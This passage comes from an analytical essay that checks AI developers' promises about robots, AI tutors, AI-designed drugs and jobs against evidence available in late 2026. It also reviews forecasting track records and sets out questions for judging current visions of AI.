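Altman's claim that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world could hardly prove false. Mullins's count would exclude it because of the word "may", and factory arms and robot vacuum cleaners have done real-world tasks for decades. Musk's forecasts for Optimus are firmer and can be checked.

In January 2025 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. In January 2026 he admitted that none was doing useful work in the factory, according to the Chinese commentator 尝鲜派 (2026), in *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*. At Davos that same month, he said some of the robots were doing "simple tasks" in the factory. He also said they would do more complex tasks by the end of 2026 and go on sale to the public by the end of 2027. "You can basically ask it to do anything you'd like," he said of the robot Tesla would be selling by then.

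By October Musk had changed the plan. Fred Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla now expects to deliver robots to outside companies around the end of 2027, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. The hands are still a problem because the fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant wear, and Musk wants to be sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. The AI isn't finished either. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars but has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks.

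Musk also told investors not to expect large-scale sales in 2027, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gives his December estimate for mass production in its title. His promise to sell the robot to the public by the end of 2027 has therefore already slipped, a year before the deadline. His dates for driverless cars slipped too, a habit that Quartz (2026) noted after the Davos conversation. Musk ended that conversation by advising people that it is better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right", which is a poor rule for setting dates.

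Other companies have already put humanoid robots into homes, though mostly with people controlling them remotely. The American-Norwegian company 1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned to have it in American homes by late 2026, according to Michał Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. In October the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that an operator in a virtual-reality headset was controlling NEO. In San Francisco, the start-up Tau Robotics sends robots to clean the homes of selected applicants for $30 an hour. Alex Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that it usually sends two, and that a remote person operates each robot with some AI help.

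If the $30 an hour covers both robots, the customer is paying $15 an hour for each operator, which is less than San Francisco's minimum wage even before the cost of the machines. Either the operators work where wages are lower or the company is losing money to gather training data. This could be a sensible way to teach robots housework, since Tesla is short of that kind of data. But so far people are still doing the cleaning, by operating the robots from outside the house.

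Chinese developers have shown robots working more independently, but in easier conditions. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a wheeled robot, the SeeLight S1, that fetched bread, heated chicken and served breakfast in a model apartment in under eight minutes on a spoken command. Its maker has also placed a first batch of 100 in household tests, which will be much more informative because real kitchens are untidy and vary. Musk himself told investors that many humanoid demonstrations only run scripted routines.

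Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Musk's vision of a robot for everyone on Earth is still very far off. Tesla hopes that a factory in Texas will eventually make ten million a year, and at that rate it would take 800 years to make one for each of the world's eight billion people.

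### Three trials of AI tutors

The promised effect of Zuckerberg's tutor is the easiest to test, because schools already measure learning and researchers can give the tutor to some pupils and not to others. Edison made a similar claim about film without a trial to support it. Three randomised trials published in 2026 had conflicting results.

The best result came from Sierra Leone. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reports that using Google's Gemini tutor in teacher-led lessons for eight weeks raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind equates this with more than a year of typical progress, but the figure is that high partly because pupils there learn little in a typical year. American pupils in their early teens gain roughly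 0.3 standard deviations a year in mathematics, so by their standard the gain would be somewhat less than a year's progress, which is still a lot for eight weeks. Google was testing its own product, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) tested an AI tutor within Khan Academy, a website of free lessons and exercises, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Scores rose slightly, but by about as much as they do when pupils use Khan Academy without the AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial shows very little about how well it teaches, though it shows quite a lot about whether children will ask it for help when nobody makes them.

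The third trial, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026), found harm. It studied the courses of 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, those with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Grades may have been lower because students let the tutor do thinking that they needed to practise themselves, but the grades alone can't show this.

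| Trial | Who | Result | How students used the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | School pupils, Sierra Leone, eight weeks | +0.26 standard deviations in mathematics | In lessons, with a teacher leading |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools, Tennessee | Small gain, similar to the website without AI | Seldom |
| Liu and colleagues | 30 instructors, one US university | −0.37 standard deviations in final grades | As part of the course |

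The three trials differ in age group, country, subject and software, so nobody can say which difference matters most. The teacher's role is a plausible candidate. In Sierra Leone a teacher decided when the class used the tutor, whereas Zuckerberg envisions a coach that each person directs alone.

The evidence so far supports his claim about fairness less than his claim about learning. He expects the tutor to give every pupil the extra help that only some parents can now afford, which should help those who are behind. But in Sierra Leone the stronger pupils gained most. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a free tutor for everybody could raise average scores while widening the gap between pupils.

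### Drugs from AI, and prescriptions from AI

No drug designed by generative AI has reached the market. The most advanced is probably rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026 the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval. Insilico calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI, and the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well (Insilico Medicine, September 2026). An earlier trial had encouraging results but was small, with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo had lost about 20.

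Rentosertib's timetable is a useful check on Amodei's hope of 50 years' progress in five. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing a biological target to having a drug candidate. Testing in people started around the beginning of 2022 and will have taken about eight years if approval comes in 2030, so AI has sped up the part that was already shorter. Amodei anticipated this objection, arguing that trials are slow mostly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. He says the COVID vaccines won approval in nine months because they worked so well, and he thinks a drug that clearly works could get through trials in about a year. He may be right, but rentosertib's benefit is modest and uncertain, so it still needs a long trial.

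Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. He missed that date, and in January 2026 he moved it to the end of 2026.

Amodei's figures for cancer don't quite follow from the trend he cites. He notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and concludes that most cancer is on course to disappear this century even without AI. At that pace, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. Fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten would therefore fall short of the 95% cut he predicts, which would take about 148 years at the old pace. So he is predicting that AI will do considerably more than speed up past progress, which is possible but needs its own argument.

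AI has moved faster into routine care. Since October 2026, Nolla Health has run a pilot in Utah in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company says is a first in the United States. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines used for chronic conditions.

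This is a modest but real form of the "help with healthcare" that Altman promised in 2024, since a patient with acne avoids a doctor's appointment. The pilot's results will have to show whether patients recover as well as those who see a doctor, and a pilot that begins with a few hundred people with a mild condition won't reveal rare mistakes.

### Capability claims compared with effect claims

| Claim | Kind | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
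|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do real cognitive work (Altman, 2025) | Capability | 2025 | True, and largely true when he wrote |
| Tesla builds 10,000 Optimus robots (Musk, 2025) | Adoption | 2025 | False |
| AI-designed drugs from Isomorphic are in clinical trials (Hassabis, 2025) | Capability | 2025 | False. He moved the date by a year. |
| AI finds novel insights (Altman, 2025) | Capability | 2026 | True, and much more strongly than he claimed |
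| Optimus does more complex factory tasks (Musk, 2026) | Capability | End of 2026 | Unlikely. Tesla was still working on the hands and the AI in October. |
| Robots do tasks in the real world (Altman, 2025) | Capability | 2027 | Already true, read loosely |
| Optimus is on sale to the public (Musk, 2026) | Adoption | End of 2027 | Unlikely. Tesla now plans to supply companies first. |

All the developers' claims that have come due, or soon will, are about what AI can do or how widely it is used. Developers dated few of their claims about its effects on daily life, and those dates fall in the 2030s or later, so none can be checked yet. The fair comparison is therefore between the capability claims that have come due and the early evidence about effects, which is much more mixed. In about three years, AI has gone from helping with homework to settling famous conjectures, while its best-tested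 use in schools has produced one clear gain, one result close to zero and one clear loss.

Among the capability claims, Altman's two successes are about software, which a company can improve and release in the same week, while the claims about Optimus and Isomorphic's drugs depend on physical processes, such as gears wearing out or patients taking a medicine for months. Seven claims are too few to establish a rule, but the difference is consistent with Amodei's earlier list of factors that would limit powerful AI, which put the speed of the outside world first.

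The effects on work are the hardest to judge. A Yale Budget Lab report cited by Fortune found no "discernible disruption" in the American labour market between late 2022 and October 2025. Goldman Sachs later counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is a small number, since American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. But companies don't always give the real reason for layoffs, and the total leaves out people they didn't hire because of AI. The count neither supports nor refutes Altman's expectation that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and even a decade of job losses could be consistent with Zuckerberg's prediction of more jobs "over time".

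Amodei's promises can't be judged until people agree on when powerful AI arrived. The proofs of autumn 2026 meet the part of his definition about solving unsolved theorems, but not, or at least not indisputably, the part about outdoing a Nobel Prize winner across most fields. If 2026 counts, the deadline for his health claims falls between 2031 and 2036. Choosing 2030 would extend it to 2040, and defenders could keep choosing later dates. Once people agree on a date, cancer death rates will provide a clear test. His claim about doubling lifespan won't have a clear test even then, and he concedes that the doubling might already have happened without anyone knowing, since nobody can live to 150 within ten years.

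Altman and Pachocki believe that by March 2028 OpenAI "may" have AI systems doing a "significant fraction" of its research. Mullins would not accept "may", and a company whose AI already writes most of its code could perhaps claim now to have passed her 15% threshold for "significant". Zuckerberg's promise that agents will free people's time has no number or date, but somebody could check it against the American Time Use Survey. If agents and robots do what he and Musk expect, the hours of housework recorded in the survey should fall.

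## How far the past record applies to today's visions

The case for discounting AI developers' visions rests on two premises. The first is that past builders' claims about daily life were usually right in the end about what people would be able to do, usually wrong about the date, and more often wrong than right about how life would improve. The second is that Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg make the same kinds of claim and, like Edison and AT&T, profit if people believe them. If both premises hold, readers should trust the claims about capability most, add years to the dates, and doubt the promised improvements until somebody measures them.

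The past record may be a poor guide to today's visions. The famous cases may be unrepresentative, AI may be unlike earlier technologies, and many forecasters have recently underestimated AI.

### Are famous visions a fair sample?

Some of the six cases, such as the Picturephone and the "You Will" advertisements, are famous because of how they turned out, so the success rates across the six are too unreliable to apply as numbers to a new vision.

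The past record is more reliable for comparing kinds of claim than for estimating overall accuracy, because a vision becomes famous as a whole. Futurama was more accurate about motorways than about congestion, but people don't remember it for that difference. Arb's scores for the three science fiction writers show the same difference.

The forecasts in the 2018 to 2024 editions of the State of AI Report point the other way. They scored 75% on industry, which includes adoption and products, but only 63% on research, counting partial hits as half. These scores cover 10 industry forecasts and 16 research forecasts, all made about a year ahead, when a company's next product is often already visible. The misses look more like those in earlier visions. Most were right about the direction but wrong about the timing, and some picked the right trend but the wrong company, as Gates did with the pocket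 computer.

Today's visions became famous before anyone knew whether they would come true. Their accuracy will probably be less extreme than that of Edison's prediction about film in schools or the "You Will" ads, with more claims that come true late or in part.

### Can AI escape the old pattern by improving itself?

Karnofsky trusts forecasts of advanced AI more than the science fiction writers' predictions because the AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of AI researchers and on long reports that weigh arguments against each other, and because the forecasters have practised giving probabilities. He adds that even forecasts as poor as Heinlein's would be reason enough to take seriously the idea that AI will transform this century.

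A one-in-three chance is a good reason to prepare for a predicted disaster but a poor reason to count on a predicted benefit, such as free evenings.

*Charitable Reads of Anti-AGI-X-Risk Arguments, Part 1* (2022) objects that some of the writers' successful predictions were very vague, such as Asimov's prediction that people would worry more about pollution. It proposes comparing today's detailed scenarios with equally detailed old ones, such as Asimov's settlements on the Moon by 2020, and finds that those have a poor record. This is a good objection to Karnofsky's average, but it matters less for Zuckerberg's vision, which is vague enough to compare fairly with Asimov's pollution prediction.

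A stronger reason to treat AI differently from, say, washing machines is that AI can help to build better AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to measure this effect in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It estimates how much faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles at regular intervals. It thinks that at a speed-up of about 20 times, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

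Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put the current speed-up at 2 and the doubling time at five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months, so the date would be spring 2028. But the starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to 2027. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 would take almost nine doublings and delay the date to 2030. Staff surveys may be unreliable, since the programmers in METR's earlier trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

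Even under the slowest of these assumptions, AI would be automating its own programming within four years. No past technology is a close precedent for this, so past delays are a weak guide to how soon AI will be able to do a given computer task.

Kurzweil also expected each advance to speed up the next, but he applied the idea far beyond computers. According to Luu, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and would be gaining more than a year within ten years. Americans were gaining about 0.2 years annually at the time. Faster chips had done little to speed up medicine. Amodei has a better argument, because he expects AI to do the research itself, but the AI would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover.

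Specialists disagree about how far AI acceleration would spread. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) notes that there are reasons to expect it to transform the economy, but that some remain sceptical. Much of the change in daily life would depend on decisions that faster research doesn't speed up, such as how a teacher runs a lesson or whether a family lets a robot watch the children.

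### Forecasters who were too slow

Recent forecasting tests give AI developers their best evidence against discounting their predictions because of past errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions put to them had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the specialists.

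An earlier contest had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI systems' scores on standard tests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and still did so in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had become more accurate.

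People who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares some of their median forecasts with others from the 2022 tournament and a 2026 panel.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Verdict |
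|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | Reached in July 2025 | Much too cautious |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Right |
| Best score on Cybench, a hacking test, in 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too cautious |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, in 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Slightly too bold |
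| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much too cautious |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Too bold |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 (2026 panel) | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Too cautious |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 (2022 tournament) | $4.50 (superforecasters), $3.50 (specialists) | $7.50 | Too bold |

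The software task in the table is measured by how long it would take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about it for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) between 20 April and 11 May, when the best AI could manage 1.5 hours. A new model doubled that before the survey closed. The experts also gave AI an even chance of handling eight-hour tasks by 2030. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that date looks too late as well.

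The forecasters underestimated revenue as well as capability. Revenue measures what customers will pay for, so they also underestimated adoption. AT&T's experience with the Picturephone would have been a poor guide to adoption, because a chatbot is useful to its first user and runs on a phone or computer the user already owns.

But much of the revenue growth came from programmers, so it doesn't show what happened in people's homes. In September 2025 Anthropic's coding tool was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents that order food or book trips were also on sale that year but struggled to find users, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

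The forecasters have tested few predictions about AI's effects. They expected public concern about AI to rise faster than it did in 2025, though concern has since grown. The 2026 panel answered some questions about daily life, and 68% of its experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Zuckerberg promises more time for connecting with others, and it is too early to judge either view.

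The tournament also gives some reason to doubt that practice at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions, which bears on Karnofsky's point about trained forecasters. Individual participants failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend. Their accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to their views about risks by 2100, so a good short-range record doesn't yet show whose long-range view to trust.

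The same forecasters who underestimated AI were too hopeful about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, 32 times the real amount, and specialists expected 60 times as much as the real amount. The forecasters overestimated two physical technologies and underestimated software, which fits the contrast between Altman's forecasts about AI research and Musk's about robots.

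Sceptics can underestimate the pace of change even when enthusiasts overestimate it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group itself estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by mid-2026 it put the figure at 70 to 90%. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had expected slower progress, now calls many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality.

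Progress at 65% of the predicted pace takes about 1.5 times as long as forecast, and progress at 80% takes 1.25 times as long. Past builders' promises that eventually came true took from 1.6 to more than four times as long as promised. Forecasts about AI software therefore seem to need a smaller discount, at least over a year or two. The comparison is rough, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions in the first grading were about computing power and none was about family life.

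### What promises do for the people who make them

Sociologists have studied why new fields promise so much. For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. In the early 1990s, a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. By the time of the interviews, people who had shared those hopes considered them naive, and one surgeon remembered talk of "clinical trials next week".

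A promise can raise a company's share price immediately, so the founders can benefit whether or not they keep it. If the promise fails, investors and patients suffer most of the harm, while the founders can move on to a newer field. Edison charged schools to rent films, so he had less to gain from a promise alone than a company that sells shares does now.

Brown and Michael also found that people who work closely with a technology are often less certain about it than those who only use the results, because they have seen experiments fail. But a scientist who is cautious in the laboratory may sound confident when asking for money, so the public vision may leave out what the technology's builders know, even when that knowledge is sound.

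Some interviewees who had watched animal transplants disappoint thought stem cells would be different. One kidney specialist reasoned that putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural, so stem cells wouldn't meet the same obstacles. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls". More than 20 years later, surgeons have put gene-edited pig kidneys into living patients, but kidneys grown from stem cells are still a laboratory project. The specialist's reason for treating stem cells as an exception was plausible but wrong. AI's ability to speed up its own development is a better reason for treating AI as an exception, since people can already measure some of the effect, but people who want to believe a technology is an exception can usually find an argument for it.

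Geels and Smit's *Failed technology futures*, a study of old predictions about computers and transport, argues that sweeping promises naturally give way to more sober ones as a technology develops. In line with this, OpenAI has dropped some of the dates from its visions since 2024, but Musk's forecasts for driverless cars stayed just as bold for ten years.

### When a vision helps to make itself true

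Promises attract investment, skilled staff and political support, which make the promised technology more likely to arrive. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks for this in Altman's and Amodei's essays of 2024. Both men say they are not prophets but go on to predict the future. They present advanced AI as the next step in history, admit risks within a hopeful story, and imply that companies like theirs are needed for it to turn out well.

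Barkett reads only two essays and doesn't study whether they persuaded anyone. He accepts that imitation and pressure from investors may explain part of the resemblance. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that such stories create a false impression of agreement that human-level AI is feasible. That complaint has lost much of its force since AI began settling famous conjectures in 2026, but even if people agreed that human-level AI is feasible, they still wouldn't know what AI will do for ordinary people.

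A vision that people believe can attract money and legal changes, which can make capability and adoption more likely but do much less for use and effect. Investors paid for Waymo's cars, and California changed its law after Google lobbied for it, so Brin's promise helped to produce driverless rides. Governments built motorways like those in Futurama, though mostly from plans older than the exhibit. But the motorways didn't end congestion, and AT&T's $500 million didn't make people want a Picturephone.

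Belief in a technology can even make its promised effect less likely. A school that buys AI tutors because everyone expects them to work may spend less on training the teachers who would make the tutors effective. Brown and Michael point out that doubts about a new treatment can keep away the partners it needs, so a sceptic's forecast of failure may also help to cause that failure.

### A worked example: a tutor for every child

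One example is the claim that by 2036 every child will have an AI tutor and learn far more. The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| Capability: the software can teach school subjects well | 0.9 |
| Adoption: nearly every child has it | 0.6 |
| Use: children use it regularly and do their own thinking | 0.5 |
| Effect: they learn far more than they would have without it | 0.5 |

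The chance that the whole claim comes true is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.135, or about 14%.

The 0.5 for use is the chance that children use the tutor well once they have a good one. As seen from today, the chance of good use is only 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, because the tutor might not work or might not reach them. Multiplying the four chances as seen from today (0.9, 0.54, 0.27 and 0.135) would count the same obstacles repeatedly and give about 2%.

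Perfect software would raise the result only from 13.5% to 15%, while raising the chance of good use from 0.5 to 0.8 would bring it to 22%. A trial that finds a way to get children to use the tutor would therefore matter more than another improvement in its mathematics. The Tennessee pupils already had capable software but seldom opened it.

Better software could also improve the later steps, and the argument that AI is different applies here. A tutor that notices when a child is guessing and refuses to do the homework may get better use and better results. If capability rises to 1, use to 0.7 and the effect to 0.6, the result is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25%. That is almost double the first figure, but the claim would still probably fail.

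The wording of a prediction affects its chance of coming true as much as the technology does. If "nearly every child" becomes "most children in rich countries", the probability of adoption might rise to 0.9. If "far more" becomes "somewhat more", the probability of the effect might rise to 0.8. With both changes, the prediction would have a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 32%.

A sceptic can abuse this method by inventing more steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 11%, and people who divide a claim that finely often forget that success at one step makes the next more likely. Four steps are enough for most visions of daily life. The method also covers only the steps listed, and children might learn far more for another reason, such as smaller classes.

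### Questions to ask of a current vision

- Which sentences are about what a machine can do, and which are about how people will live? Evidence for one is often presented as if it supported the other.
- Has anyone outside the company seen the thing work in an ordinary home, school or street? If so, was a person operating it remotely?
- Is there a date, and does it depend on software, or on factories, patients and building permits? Software dates for AI deserve a smaller discount than the rest.
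- Who else has to change their habits, and do they have a reason to? Zuckerberg's agent needs access to a person's health records and bank account, so hospitals and banks would have to agree.
- Would people have to give up something that still works, such as a textbook or their own car?
- What will people do when the task becomes easier? They may do more of it, as they did with laundry.
- Would the claim probably come true without the technology?
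- What did the same person predict last time, and has the deadline moved?
- Who gains if people believe the claim today, and who pays if it fails? A school that cancels its textbooks bears a cost that the builder doesn't.
- What measurement would show that the promised effect had not happened? Ask the company what figure it expects, and by which year.
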